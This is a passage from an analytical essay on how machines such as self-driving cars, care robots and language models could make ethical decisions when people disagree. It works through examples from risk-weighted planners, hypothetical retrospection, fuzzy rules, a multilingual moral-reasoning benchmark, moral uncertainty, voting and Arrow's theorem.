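12w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + 6w

The two scores are equal at w = 0.6. The vehicle passes close to the cyclist if w is higher and moves into the oncoming lane if w is lower.

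Accounting for responsibility can change the answer again. If the cyclist is riding illegally without lights and the designer counts harm to him at half its usual weight, passing close has a total of 5.5 and a worst-off score of 4.5, compared with 10 and 6 for passing wide, so the vehicle now passes close whatever the value of w. Many people would accept some discount for fault, but others would say a missing light is no reason to put someone in more danger.

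The maximum acceptable risk matters just as much. A limit of 10 points per person allows both manoeuvres, a limit of 8 allows only passing wide, and a limit of 5 requires the vehicle to stay behind the cyclist. A companion paper from Munich, *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making*, tries to set such a limit by comparing automated vehicles with other kinds of transport and allowing for the ethical and psychological effects that influence whether people accept them. This is a sensible starting point, but it makes the limit depend partly on what people will tolerate, and a society used to dangerous roads might tolerate more risk.

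#### What the simulations tested

The Munich group ran the planner in about 2,000 simulated scenarios, which included various types of street in regions such as Europe, the United States and China. The simulations could show that the planner finds an answer in time and how each principle shifts risk from one road user to another. This improves on many earlier planners, which considered only a few manoeuvres and stopped the vehicle in unclear cases.

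But a simulation of Chinese streets does not show what Chinese road users think of the result. The principles came from a European panel, and the group did not claim to have settled the matter for everyone. According to the university's own account (TUM, 2023), future work will have to consider cultural differences in ethical decision-making, and the group had so far validated the algorithm only in simulation, with street tests to follow.

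In *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (2024), Franziska Poszler, one of the planner's three designers, proposes a model for how self-driving vehicles should make decisions and lists value-laden terms in it that still need technical definitions. She also notes that companies must program these decisions in advance, and that even the distance a vehicle keeps from others affects what counts as a fair distribution of risk.

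A more recent planner, described in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, makes one of these moral choices adjustable. It can switch between minimising the risk to its own vehicle, to another road user or to everyone together. This makes the choice visible, but somebody still has to decide which setting the vehicle uses.

### Rejecting options that would look like mistakes

The Munich planner scores each manoeuvre in advance. In another method, hypothetical retrospection, the decision-maker imagines looking back on the decision from each possible outcome. Hansson developed this method for people, and Kolker and colleagues turned it into a program.

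Their first example is a choice between an apple and a coin toss that wins a holiday in Hawaii on heads and nothing on tails. Someone who tosses the coin and loses can still defend the choice because the odds were good, whereas someone who takes the apple can later see that they gave up a good chance of something far better. The procedure therefore recommends the toss.

To apply this idea, the program takes every possible outcome of every option and asks two questions about it:

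1. Would some outcome of another option have been better according to a moral principle?
2. Could the chooser have foreseen this, because the other option had the better prospects according to that principle?

If both answers are yes, the outcome shows that the choice was a mistake. An option's acceptability is 1 minus the total probability of such outcomes, so bad luck alone doesn't lower it. The program picks the option with the highest acceptability.

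One advantage of the method in dilemmas is that it can still return an option when every choice is open to objection. Kolker and colleagues mention another framework, ECAS, that may find no moral solution. The program also accepts rough probabilities, such as "almost certain", which it treats as 93%, give or take 6 points. It doesn't penalize an option for this vagueness, whereas the low-uncertainty criterion would.

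#### The library case

Kolker and colleagues tested the program on an invented case. A student asks a university's automated library for help the night before a test. Its records of other students' loans indicate that one book is very useful. Recommending it would help the student but use the others' data without their consent.

If the system recommends the book, there is a 0.6 chance that the student uses it. The student has a 0.7 chance of passing with the book and 0.3 without it. The chance of passing is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 if the system recommends the book, compared with 0.3 if it doesn't. There is also a 0.05 chance that the other students find out that their data was used.

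The researchers kept these probabilities fixed and changed only the moral inputs.

| Moral input | Acceptability of recommending | Acceptability of not recommending | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only passing matters | 1 | 0.3 | Recommend |
| Discovery is as bad as passing is good | 1 | 0.3 | Recommend |
| Discovery is five times as bad as passing is good | 0.95 | 1 | Don't recommend |
| Discovery is immeasurably worse | 0.95 | 1 | Don't recommend |
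| Passing matters, but misusing data is forbidden | 0 | 0.3 | Don't recommend |

The answer changes when discovery becomes 4.8 times as bad as passing is good, because 0.54 − 0.05 × 4.8 = 0.3. A library that set the figure at 4.7 would recommend the book, and one that set it at 4.9 would not. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that exact utilities are subjective. They say it is not their place to choose one moral theory for machines, and that implementers will have to choose according to what the people affected require.

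All three criteria need a definition of harm. If only failing the test counts as harm, recommending the book is less likely to cause harm (a probability of 0.46) than saying nothing (0.7). If using someone's data without consent also counts, recommending the book is certain to cause harm, so the criterion of low certainty favours saying nothing.

Putting some harms in a higher class than others avoids having to choose an exact number, but the program then gives the higher class priority however unlikely the harm is. A one-in-a-billion chance of discovery would outweigh any improvement in the student's chance of passing, much as infinite severity made every car journey equally risky.

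#### The insulin dilemma

The library makes only one decision, whereas many machines have to plan a series of actions. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) extended the method to plans and tested it on a standard dilemma. Hal is diabetic and has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it.

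In the simple version, Hal needs to survive for two hours. If he waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour, so his chance of surviving both is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he steals the insulin, there is a 0.6 chance that both live, a 0.15 chance that only Hal dies, a 0.15 chance that only Carla dies and a 0.1 chance that both die. The expected number of deaths is 0.84 if he waits and 0.15 + 0.15 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5 if he steals. The probability that anyone dies is also lower if he steals, 0.4 compared with 0.84. If only deaths count as harm, Hal should steal the insulin under the three-criteria rule.

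Hypothetical retrospection gives an answer only after somebody has ranked the moral principles. For their main experiment, the researchers used a more detailed version in which Hal can search the house, leave money for Carla or be arrested on the way. They ranked the principles in different ways:

- If Hal's welfare and Carla's rank equally, Hal steals.
- If Carla's welfare comes first, he waits, because no risk to her is permissible.
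- If Hal's welfare comes first, he steals, because any chance of saving him justifies the risk to her.
- If an absolute ban on stealing ranks equally with both people's welfare, he still steals.

The last result looks odd for an absolute ban. For each principle, the program calculates the probability that a plan leads to an outcome open to objection. It adds these probabilities and chooses the plan with the lowest total. The ban raises the total for stealing only from 0.109 to 0.237, probably because Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying every ten minutes in this version, so he usually dies before he finds the insulin and few outcomes involve a theft.

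The same three principles give the opposite answer in the simple version. Stealing always breaks the ban there, which adds 1 to its total, and the 0.25 chance of killing Carla brings that total to 1.25. Waiting totals only 0.84, from the chance that Hal dies, so he should wait. Two programmers could therefore agree on the dilemma and on how the principles rank, and still get different answers because one described Hal's walk to the house in more detail.

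The experiment shows that the planner can handle several moral principles over many steps in less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. It was not meant to show whether Hal should steal. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of principles to stakeholders (owners, regulators or the people affected), who must approve a system before anyone uses it. They recommend the current algorithm only for small problems, because they expect the computing time and memory it needs to grow exponentially.

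### Scoring risk with fuzzy rules

The designers in these examples could state probabilities, but the inputs are often vaguer, such as how ill a patient is. Dyoub and Lisi (2025) use fuzzy logic for such cases in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*. Their example is a care robot whose patient, a competent adult, refuses her medicine. The robot has to decide whether to accept her refusal or try to change her mind.

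The robot rates two things from 0 to 10, the severity of her illness and her mental condition. The program then converts each rating into degrees of membership in overlapping categories. A severity of 6, for example, might count as medium to degree 0.7 and high to degree 0.3. Rules that human experts wrote by hand turn these categories into a level of risk:

| Severity of illness | Good mental condition | Average mental condition | Bad mental condition |
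|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |
| Medium | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| High | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |

The program combines whatever rules apply into a single risk score from 0% to 100%. If the risk is low, the robot accepts the refusal. If it is medium, the robot tries again later, and if it is high, the robot tries again immediately.

The table contains more moral judgment than it appears to. Dyoub and Lisi explain that the dilemma is a conflict between respecting the patient's autonomy and the duties to help her and avoid harming her, but the score measures only the risk of physical harm. A patient with a severe illness and an average mental condition gets an immediate second attempt, even though she is competent to refuse. A doctor who gave autonomy more weight might write "accept" in that cell while agreeing about the patient's health.

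#### Checking the rules

According to Dyoub and Lisi, most work on building ethical machines includes no evaluation or only an informal one. They did more to check their own model, first looking for structural faults, such as contradictory or circular rules, and finding none. They then compared it with a reference model based on domain experts' knowledge.

The comparison showed that the rules left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, so the researchers added these consequences. They then tested the revised model on two cases. For a patient with a severe illness and a bad mental condition, the experts expected the model to support "high risk" to a degree above 0.7, and it gave 0.72. For a patient with a moderate illness, a good mental condition and moderate long-term consequences, they expected support above 0.7 for trying again later. The model gave 0.64, so it failed this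 test. Dyoub and Lisi concluded that the model still had errors to correct.

This kind of test is valuable because a model can fail it, but passing would show only that the model agrees with the experts who supplied the reference. Dyoub and Lisi say that developers could also base the reference on non-experts' opinions or legal standards, and that each choice has limitations. A different set of rules might pass if the reference came from relatives who believe that the family should decide. Dyoub and Lisi had built only the part that scores risk and were still working on the complete decision system.

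#### Weighing several kinds of risk

*ff4ERA* combines the same kind of risk score with a certainty factor and a weight for each type of risk, such as physical harm or loss of autonomy. Experts set the weights by comparing risks in pairs, using phrases such as "moderate importance". The framework converts that phrase into the three numbers 2, 3 and 4 to allow for imprecision.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the framework multiplied each risk by its certainty factor and its weight. The risk of physical harm is 60 with a certainty factor of 0.8, and the risk to autonomy is 40 with a certainty factor of 0.9. With equal weights of 0.5, physical harm scores 24 and autonomy scores 18. If the experts change the weights to 0.4 for physical harm and 0.6 for autonomy, physical harm scores 19.2 and autonomy 21.6, so autonomy becomes the greater concern.

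The framework's own tests support the same conclusion. When the researchers varied all the inputs together, the experts' weights and certainty factors had the dominant influence on the scores. The researchers reasonably treat this as confirmation that the framework works as designed, but it also means that experts with different priorities could get quite different results from the same sensors.

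The certainty factors in *ff4ERA* conflict with the low-uncertainty criterion. They give a risk less weight when the evidence is poor, so that the machine does not rely too heavily on imprecise information, whereas the criterion counts poor evidence against the option. Two designers who both wanted to take uncertainty seriously could therefore push a machine toward opposite decisions.

### Language models in six languages

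A language model can read a description of almost any dilemma and reply with a verdict, so a designer doesn't need to write a rule for each situation. But its training may favour some languages and the values that go with them, so it may be further from a method that works everywhere than it seems.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, tested small models on dilemmas in English, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. They adapted 345 English situations to the other languages, and native speakers checked the adaptations. For example, if a story mentioned Amazon, the Korean version might refer to Naver or Kakao. The final set has 1,852 situations, each with five descriptions of people whose values differ.

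The model has to classify an action as acceptable, unacceptable or ambiguous from a described person's point of view. In one case, an Oregon fire chief let firefighters keep wood from trees they had cut down. The described person values ethical conduct in public service but also believes in forgiving honest mistakes. Punishing the chief should be classified as ambiguous, but an untrained model classified it as acceptable.

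Lee and colleagues gave the models 37 moral considerations, such as duties, relationships and maximin. Each model selected those relevant to the situation and then used them to reason in the user's language. The researchers also trained each model on examples of its own reasoning that had led to correct answers.

They measured accuracy with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that weights the three possible answers equally. These are the scores for their main model, Qwen3-4B, when it used the list of considerations.

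| Language | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| English | 70.97 | 73.75 |
| Spanish | 63.70 | 67.00 |
| Malay | 61.13 | 65.45 |
| Chinese | 59.21 | 62.26 |
| Korean | 50.38 | 57.88 |
| Hindi | 47.10 | 50.45 |

Training helped in every language, but the gap between English and Hindi remained about 23 points. A hospital that used this model in both languages would get noticeably worse service in Hindi. The models in the study had only about 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the largest models of 2026 may do much better.

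The scores measure whether a verdict fits the described person's values, not whether it is morally right. This makes it possible to grade the model without settling any moral dispute. Like the relativistic car, the model applies values that someone else supplied, so it could score 100 by faithfully applying those of a cruel person.

#### Whether verdicts change with the language

The study also wasn't designed to test whether a model judges the same dilemma differently in different languages, because the stories changed between versions. Earlier researchers translated dilemmas directly, which makes comparison easier but can bring in foreign settings such as Thanksgiving. Utkarsh Agarwal and others claim in the title of a 2024 paper, which Lee and colleagues cite, that models' ethical reasoning depends on the language of the prompt. Sualeha Farid and others called their 2025 paper on mismatches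 between languages *One model, many morals*. If a model changes its verdict when only the language changes, it fails the test of uniformity, and a traveller could get a different answer in the same hospital by switching languages.

Lee and colleagues found that different considerations improved accuracy in different languages. Thinking about moral uncertainty in terms of probabilities raised the English score by 9.6 points. In Spanish, the most helpful consideration was authority based on relationships, which added 11.8 points. Considerations about moral uncertainty lowered the scores in Korean and Chinese. The researchers attribute these patterns to culture and suggest, for instance, that Confucian obligations call for a definite moral position.

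There are reasons to be cautious about that explanation. The researchers used language as a stand-in for culture, so Spanish speakers in Madrid, Lima and Mexico City count as one culture. When they trained the model in one language and tested it in another, the gains depended more on how similar the languages were in structure than on how similar their cultures were. Training in Korean raised the Hindi score by 2.1 points, and training in Hindi raised the Korean score by the same amount. Chinese and Korean share a Confucian background, but training in Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training in Korean lowered the Chinese score by 0.4.

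The choice of considerations also depended on the model. When different models selected considerations for the same situations, their agreement score was 0.259, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Even a single model run repeatedly scored only 0.468. Different models at two hospitals could therefore decide the same dilemma on different grounds.

In a small English sample, training made the main model mention 61% of the considerations it had selected, up from 52%. Lee and colleagues distinguish mentioning considerations from weighing them against each other, and they found cases in which the model mentioned more considerations without weighing them. They leave the problem of weighing to future work. A designer faces the same problem when choosing w for a vehicle, as does an expert when comparing physical harm with autonomy, but in a language model the weights are hidden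 and may change from one run to the next.

### General methods and general answers

Several of these researchers claim that their methods are general. Geisslinger and colleagues claim this for traffic situations, Dyoub and Lisi say their format can represent ethical decision models in any domain, and Kolker and colleagues call their framework theory-neutral. These claims are plausible, but they concern methods that people can use with different values. Dyoub and Lisi even suggest that concentrating on the values of one domain may be more practical than looking for a universal moral theory.

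A defender of the three criteria could say that these researchers were more cautious than they needed to be. Their experiments do not rule out a universal set of weights. Running the planner with different weights in 2,000 scenarios shows what each setting does, but one of those settings might still be correct everywhere.

To support that claim, researchers would need a different test. Dyoub and Lisi describe Michael Anderson and colleagues' "ethical Turing test", in which a machine and an ethicist face the same dilemmas and the machine passes if enough of its choices match the ethicist's. Researchers could extend this by recruiting ethicists, patients and road users in many countries while keeping the machine's weights fixed. If people everywhere approved of the same choices, even after hearing objections, that would be good evidence that the machine's rule is accepted, though not proof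 that it is correct.

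## Whether a shared procedure can replace a shared rule

People who disagree about what to do can still agree on how to decide. Two political parties may want opposite tax policies but both accept the result of an election. So someone who gives up defending one set of harm weights for the whole world could still make the weaker claim that all societies could share a procedure for handling moral disagreement. Unlike the three-criteria rule, this procedure would take people's moral views as input, along with the facts about the options.

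### Three ways to handle a disagreement

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, asks how an all-purpose machine should decide when the people it affects disagree about what is right. She starts with easier disagreements. If Alice thinks a cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, one of them is mistaken, so the machine should treat their opinions as evidence. If Carla wants to ski on a joint holiday and Dan wants to snorkel, neither is mistaken, so the machine should look for a fair compromise. With moral disagreement, it isn't obvious which approach is right, and there is another possibility, which is to apply a moral theory regardless. Robinson sorts existing proposals accordingly:

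- **Moral solutions** apply a moral theory or principle and largely ignore who believes what.
- **Compromise solutions** combine the views people hold, for example by a vote.
- **Epistemic solutions** treat the disagreement as evidence about which view is true.

The three-criteria rule is a moral solution, which Robinson considers the weakest kind. A designer who picks a theory may pick the wrong one, and people who reject the theory may not accept its verdicts. Looking for principles that everyone already accepts is safer, but it doesn't settle the questions people disagree about.

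Some researchers look instead for principles that people would accept behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose without knowing their place in society. Townsend and colleagues cite experiments in which people behind such a veil were more likely to favour the worst-off, whatever their initial attitudes to risk. But Robinson points out that people can disagree about what they would choose behind the veil and about how much a hypothetical choice matters. Even if everyone behind the veil would want cars that give their passengers no priority, most real people might want the opposite.

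Robinson finds no clear winner between compromise and epistemic solutions. A compromise may not be easier to accept, because people who lose a vote may still reject the result, and a machine that gives everyone's opinion equal weight as evidence might be just as acceptable. Epistemic solutions aim at the moral truth, but a vote might also come close to it if individual mistakes cancel out. However, a majority could be as wrong about morality as it would be about physics.

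Robinson assumes that there are moral facts, and says that compromise may be the only sensible approach if there aren't. Relativists have a further reason to doubt epistemic solutions, because if two doctors in different societies are each right by their own society's standards, their disagreement is not evidence that either is mistaken.

#### Disagreement about the procedure itself

Suppose people disagree about whether the law should require seat belts, and someone proposes a vote. Others may object that a majority should not decide a question of personal freedom. The group then needs a way to settle that disagreement, which people might also dispute. In Robinson's example, a machine treats the disagreement about voting as evidence, concludes that a vote is the best option, and then combines people's views on seat belts into a compromise such as a small fine. But the machine also needed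 a starting point, and people could have objected to that.

This is the main difficulty for the weaker claim. Robinson responds by choosing the starting point by moral risk, meaning the chance of getting things morally wrong and what would be lost as a result. An option that every plausible theory permits carries little moral risk, even if it isn't the best one. Which procedure is less risky depends on the case and the quality of the information. A vote on healthcare that a machine inferred from people's Amazon purchases could be riskier than a view it built from the opinions of moral philosophers. With better information about what people think, the vote might be safer.

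It is sensible to ask about moral risk, but estimating it requires a view about how bad each mistake would be. Someone who cares most about freedom will think it worse to require seat belts wrongly than to wrongly leave them optional, and someone who cares most about public health will think the opposite. Robinson accepts that her proposal doesn't clearly favour any of the three kinds of solution. She hopes only that supporters of all three could agree to use it to compare them.

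### Averaging over moral theories

The most popular epistemic procedure is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The chooser gives each moral theory a credence, which is a probability that the theory is correct, and scores each option by how good or bad it is according to that theory. If c(t) is the credence in theory t and v(t, a) is the value it gives to option a, the expected choiceworthiness of a is the sum, over all theories, of

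c(t) × v(t, a)

This works like expected harm, with moral theories in place of the ways things could turn out.

Telling the patient with a fatal illness caused a total harm of 3. Withholding the news caused a harm of 2.5 if autonomy counts half as much as distress and 4 if it counts fully. A doctor who gives each view a credence of 0.5 expects a harm of 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.25 from withholding, which is more than 3, so she tells the patient. If her credence in the full weight is q, the expected harm from withholding is 2.5 + 1.5q. This is less than 3 when q is below 1/3, so a doctor with a credence of 0.2 would withhold the news.

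Two hospitals could therefore share this procedure and still treat the same patient differently. To get the same answer reliably, they would also need similar credences. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines credence as the extent to which a given society supports a theory. Credences would then vary between countries, which would make the procedure closer to a compromise. Credences based on worldwide evidence would give both hospitals the same answer, but Robinson notes that people often disagree about what counts as good evidence in morality.

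Some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty should affect decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral decisions under uncertainty, they hold that what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles, not on what anyone believes about them. Critics reply that the true principles are hard to discover, and people still have to decide. This reply seems especially strong for a designer who has to put a number into the software.

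A simpler procedure is to follow whichever theory seems most probable. This seems reckless when someone has a credence of 0.49 that a species of animal matters morally, because they could still do massive harm to these animals for a very slight human benefit. Someone who spreads their credence over hundreds of slightly different theories might also end up following one to which they give a credence of less than 0.01.

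#### When one theory decides everything

Szabo and colleagues describe a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. The room on the right contains one collapsed person, who will die without help. Four people live in the room on the left, with a 50% chance that they are at home. If the robot goes left, one person dies. If it goes right, the expected number of deaths is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Minimising risk, measured as expected deaths, therefore favours going left, while minimising the certainty of a death favours going right, because a death is then only 50% likely.

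The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory and 0.01 in a theory that gives it a near-absolute duty to save a person in immediate danger.

| Choice | Utilitarian value | Duty-based value | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, against the theory it is almost certain is correct. The duty-based theory determines the choice whenever the robot's credence in it is above 1/9,001, or about 0.0001. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Szabo and colleagues think it defeats the democratic purpose of considering several theories and would make a society unlikely to accept the robot.

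The result also depends on the scale each theory uses. If the designer divided the duty-based values by 1,000, the totals would be −1.09 for the left room and −1.99 for the right, so the robot would go left. Neither theory includes a way to convert its units into the other's. The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks this problem can't be solved. Szabo and colleagues assume that the theories already share a scale, and argue that designers can't simply shrink the larger numbers, because some moral rules, such as the ban on torture, are supposed to outweigh almost everything else.

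One way to represent an absolute duty without infinite numbers is to cap the value of other considerations. The encyclopedia gives an example in which saving lives is never worth more than 100 in total and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. An act certain to kill an innocent person would then be wrong, however many lives it saved, but an act with up to a 10% risk of killing one could be acceptable. Both numbers are moral judgements, and societies could disagree about them.

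Szabo and colleagues suggest averaging only after discarding the most extreme scores, or using the median instead of the average. The median here is the utilitarian value, so the robot would go left. They prove that the median is not vulnerable to fanaticism. But if the robot had credences of 0.51 and 0.49 in the two theories, the median would always follow the more probable one, even if the rooms hardly differed under that theory and one of them was catastrophic under the other. Hypothetical retrospection, as Kolker and colleagues use it, ranks theories in order of priority instead.

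A more recent proposal, *Accounting for Context* (2026), lets credences vary with the situation. In one version of the firefighting example, the robot's credence in utilitarianism is 0.2 when it assesses the left room and 0.6 when it assesses the right. This could make the procedure more sensitive to local circumstances, but the designers have to justify more numbers. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, warns that philosophers have drawn practical conclusions from moral uncertainty "too simplistically".

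Expected choiceworthiness is neutral in that it can include any theory that assigns numerical values to actions. But the designer chooses which theories to include, and people who believe that their duties to their parents can't be traded off against other things may object to giving those duties a number. Even people who share a religion can disagree about how to act under moral uncertainty. In the seventeenth century, Jansenist theologians held that people should avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong, while the more permissive Jesuits thought an action could be acceptable if it was probably allowed.

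### Voting on dilemmas

The best-developed compromise procedure for automated vehicles uses the Moral Machine data. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, argue that machines can settle dilemmas by combining people's opinions, even if nobody knows the correct principles. Their system has four steps:

1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes.
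2. Software uses each voter's answers to estimate how much weight they give to features such as the number of victims.
3. It averages the weights of all the voters.
4. In an emergency, the vehicle scores the available outcomes with the average weights and picks the best.

The researchers ran the first three steps on about 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million voters. They average the weights in advance because a vehicle can't consult millions of voters in a split second. They intend the vote to apply only when the dilemma can't be avoided technically and the law doesn't settle it.

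Suppose a vehicle must hit either one child or two adults. Each of three voters assigns harm points to any death and extra points if the victim is a child.

| Voter | Points per death | Extra points for a child | Hit one child | Hit two adults | Preferred choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Hit the adults |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Hit the adults |
| Chloe | 4 | 1 | 5 | 8 | Hit the child |
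| Average | 2 | 1.67 | 3.67 | 4 | Hit the child |

Two of the three voters would spare the child, but the vehicle hits the child because Chloe's weights are larger. In the researchers' model, voters who answer more consistently tend to get larger weights, so averaging can give them more influence.

In practice, the average model seems to rarely disagree with a vote among the models of individual voters. Noothigattu and colleagues simulated such a vote in 3,000 test cases, and the result matched the average model's choice 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. So the average is a good summary of the individual models, but the test doesn't show whether the voters would accept the vehicle's decisions.

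#### Whose votes count

Noothigattu and colleagues give each voter equal importance, but their voters chose to visit a website, and countries with more visitors have more influence. A worldwide vote would need a better way to allocate votes. Suppose 10 million people in one country want vehicles to put the young first, while 2 million people in each of two other countries want equal treatment. Putting the young first wins by 10 million votes to 4 million if each person has one vote, but loses by two votes to one if each country does. Robinson assumes for simplicity that everyone affected gets the same weight, and leaves open whether they should.

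Choosing voters may be easier for a narrower task than for automated vehicles, which could affect anyone who is ever near a road. Some of the same researchers worked on a system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom made up to 100 comparisons. The software predicted their answers with about 90% accuracy.

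The voting data may also be poor. Moral Machine visitors made only about 14 comparisons each. In simulations with artificial voters, the system picked the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100. In *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, Sivill (2019) doubts whether people take questions in a game seriously. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out.

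#### Protecting minorities

Later researchers made better predictions from these few answers by assuming that members of a group hold similar views. Sivill questions a version of this assumption, that individuals' views cluster closely around their group's norm. If that version is wrong, the software could shift its predictions of a minority's views towards the majority's before anyone counts the votes.

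Even an accurate vote can treat a minority badly. Suppose 60% of a city's residents own cars and want vehicles to protect passengers first, while the other 40% walk and want them to protect pedestrians. Under majority rule, the 40% lose every vote and are also the people the result puts in danger.

A city could reduce this problem by drawing lots, so that vehicles protected pedestrians first in 40% of cases, but this would make the vehicles less predictable. The city could also exclude some features from the decision. Noothigattu and colleagues recognise that people may object to decisions based on gender or profession, both of which are in their data. These limits would need some protection from the vote, or the majority could remove them.

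A system for matching kidney donors with patients limits voting in a different way. Rachel Freedman and colleagues asked 289 people to compare types of patient, but used the answers only to break ties between plans that would each match the largest possible number of patients. The voters could therefore never reduce the number of transplants. But somebody decided, without a vote, that the number of transplants comes first.

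Voting is not neutral between cultures either, because it treats everyone as an equally good judge. Deferring to superiors was one of the seven kinds of behaviour that Curry and colleagues found people praising across the world, and some societies leave hard moral questions to elders or religious scholars. Such a society might accept a vote on traffic rules, but it would probably resist one on whether to tell patients that they are dying.

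### What Arrow's theorem does and does not rule out

Voting also has a mathematical limit, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-twentieth century. Suppose one voter cares only about low uncertainty, one only about low certainty and one only about low risk. They rank the sure bruise (A), the small chance of death (B) and the larger chance of a sprain (C) as ABC, BCA and CAB respectively. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is the same cycle that the three criteria produced.

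Arrow asked whether any other procedure could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions, which are roughly these:

- The procedure works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a collective ranking, never a cycle.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
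- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

When there are at least three options and more than one voter, no procedure meets all five conditions. The Borda count, a common alternative to majority voting, gives points for each place in a voter's ranking and fails the fourth condition. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, two equal groups rank five options. One group ranks them X, U, V, Y, W and the other Y, W, X, U, V. With 4 points for first place and 0 for last, X beats Y by 6 points to 5. If U and V are removed, Y beats X by 3 points to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. The minimax regret rule had the same weakness.

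Some political theorists, following William Riker, think the theorem shows that "the will of the people" is an incoherent idea. Others think it is unreasonable to demand all five conditions. There are several ways around it:

- **Offer only two options.** Majority voting then meets all the conditions, although somebody has to choose which two.
- **Rely on patterns in people's views.** If voters differ only in how cautious they want a vehicle to be, and each prefers options closer to their own ideal, majority voting doesn't produce cycles.
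- **Ask how strongly people feel.** The theorem applies to procedures that use only rankings, so scores or grades can avoid it.
- **Draw lots.** As *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) states the theorem, it covers only deterministic rules, which always give the same result for the same votes.

Noothigattu and colleagues avoid cycles by giving each outcome a single average score. They prove that the same outcome would then win under many common voting rules, and *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) proves similar results for other classes of voting rules. But this agreement depends on the model of society's preferences, and the average scores would not show a cycle in the real voters' views.

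Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. In his view, nobody can say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh an opposite preference in someone else. This resembles the problem of comparing moral theories, and anyone who uses scores to avoid Arrow's theorem has to solve it or assume a solution.

So the theorem doesn't rule out a shared voting procedure, but societies would have to choose which condition to give up, and they might choose differently. The theorem also has no bearing on whether the winning option is morally correct.

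### A common minimum with local variation

Societies could instead agree on a few limits and settle everything else locally. In an invented extension of the diagnosis case, three societies weigh autonomy differently, and a doctor has a third option, to say nothing unless the patient asks.

| Option | Distress | Loss of autonomy | Total with a weight of 0.2 | Total with a weight of 0.5 | Total with a weight of 2 |
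|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Say nothing unless the patient asks | 1.5 | 1 | 1.7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Lie even if the patient asks | 1 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7 |

Without a common minimum, doctors in the first society lie, those in the second wait for the patient to ask, and those in the third tell. If all three societies agree never to lie to a patient who asks, doctors in the first society will wait too. The other two societies keep their own practices, and the three don't have to agree on a weight.

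Rawls used the idea of an overlapping consensus to explain how people with very different beliefs could support the same limits, each for their own reasons. A religious person might support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist might support it because the state should not police belief. Rawls developed the idea for democratic societies and expected agreement only among people with reasonable views, so applying it to the whole world extends it considerably.

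Human rights are the most obvious candidate for a worldwide minimum. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Robinson quotes, suggests that if there is a global overlapping consensus on human rights, AI systems could follow them without imposing anyone's values on others. No country voted against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, although eight abstained and much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule. In 1947, the American Anthropological Association had warned that such a declaration might express only the values of Western Europe and America.

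UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is a more recent attempt at a worldwide minimum. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted it, though the United States was not a member at the time, and it is not legally binding. It combines values such as human dignity and diversity with principles such as fairness, privacy and human oversight. When its principles conflict, it calls for assessing the context, within the limits of human rights.

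This is good evidence that governments with very different traditions can agree on a list of principles, but weaker evidence that their citizens agree or that everyone understands the principles in the same way. Germany's constitutional court relied on human dignity in the hijacked plane case, but a court elsewhere could accept the same principle and reach the opposite conclusion.

A minimum also leaves many dilemmas unresolved. Several options may satisfy it, as telling and waiting do above, or every option may break it, as when a vehicle must endanger one person's life or another's. More limits would settle more cases, but fewer societies would accept them all. Robinson therefore treats the search for agreement as a first step, after which people need another way to handle any remaining disagreement.

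A short list of limits is probably the least culturally biased of the three procedures, because people can accept it without sharing a theory or a voting system. But it is not completely neutral. A doctor who believes that families should decide what patients are told will see the ban on lying as a foreign value, even if her government has agreed to it.

### Returning hard cases to people

Machines could also pass unresolved cases to people. UNESCO's Recommendation says that, as a rule, people should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI systems. Robinson notes that one way to reduce moral risk is to keep machines out of particularly sensitive decisions, such as when to launch nuclear missiles.

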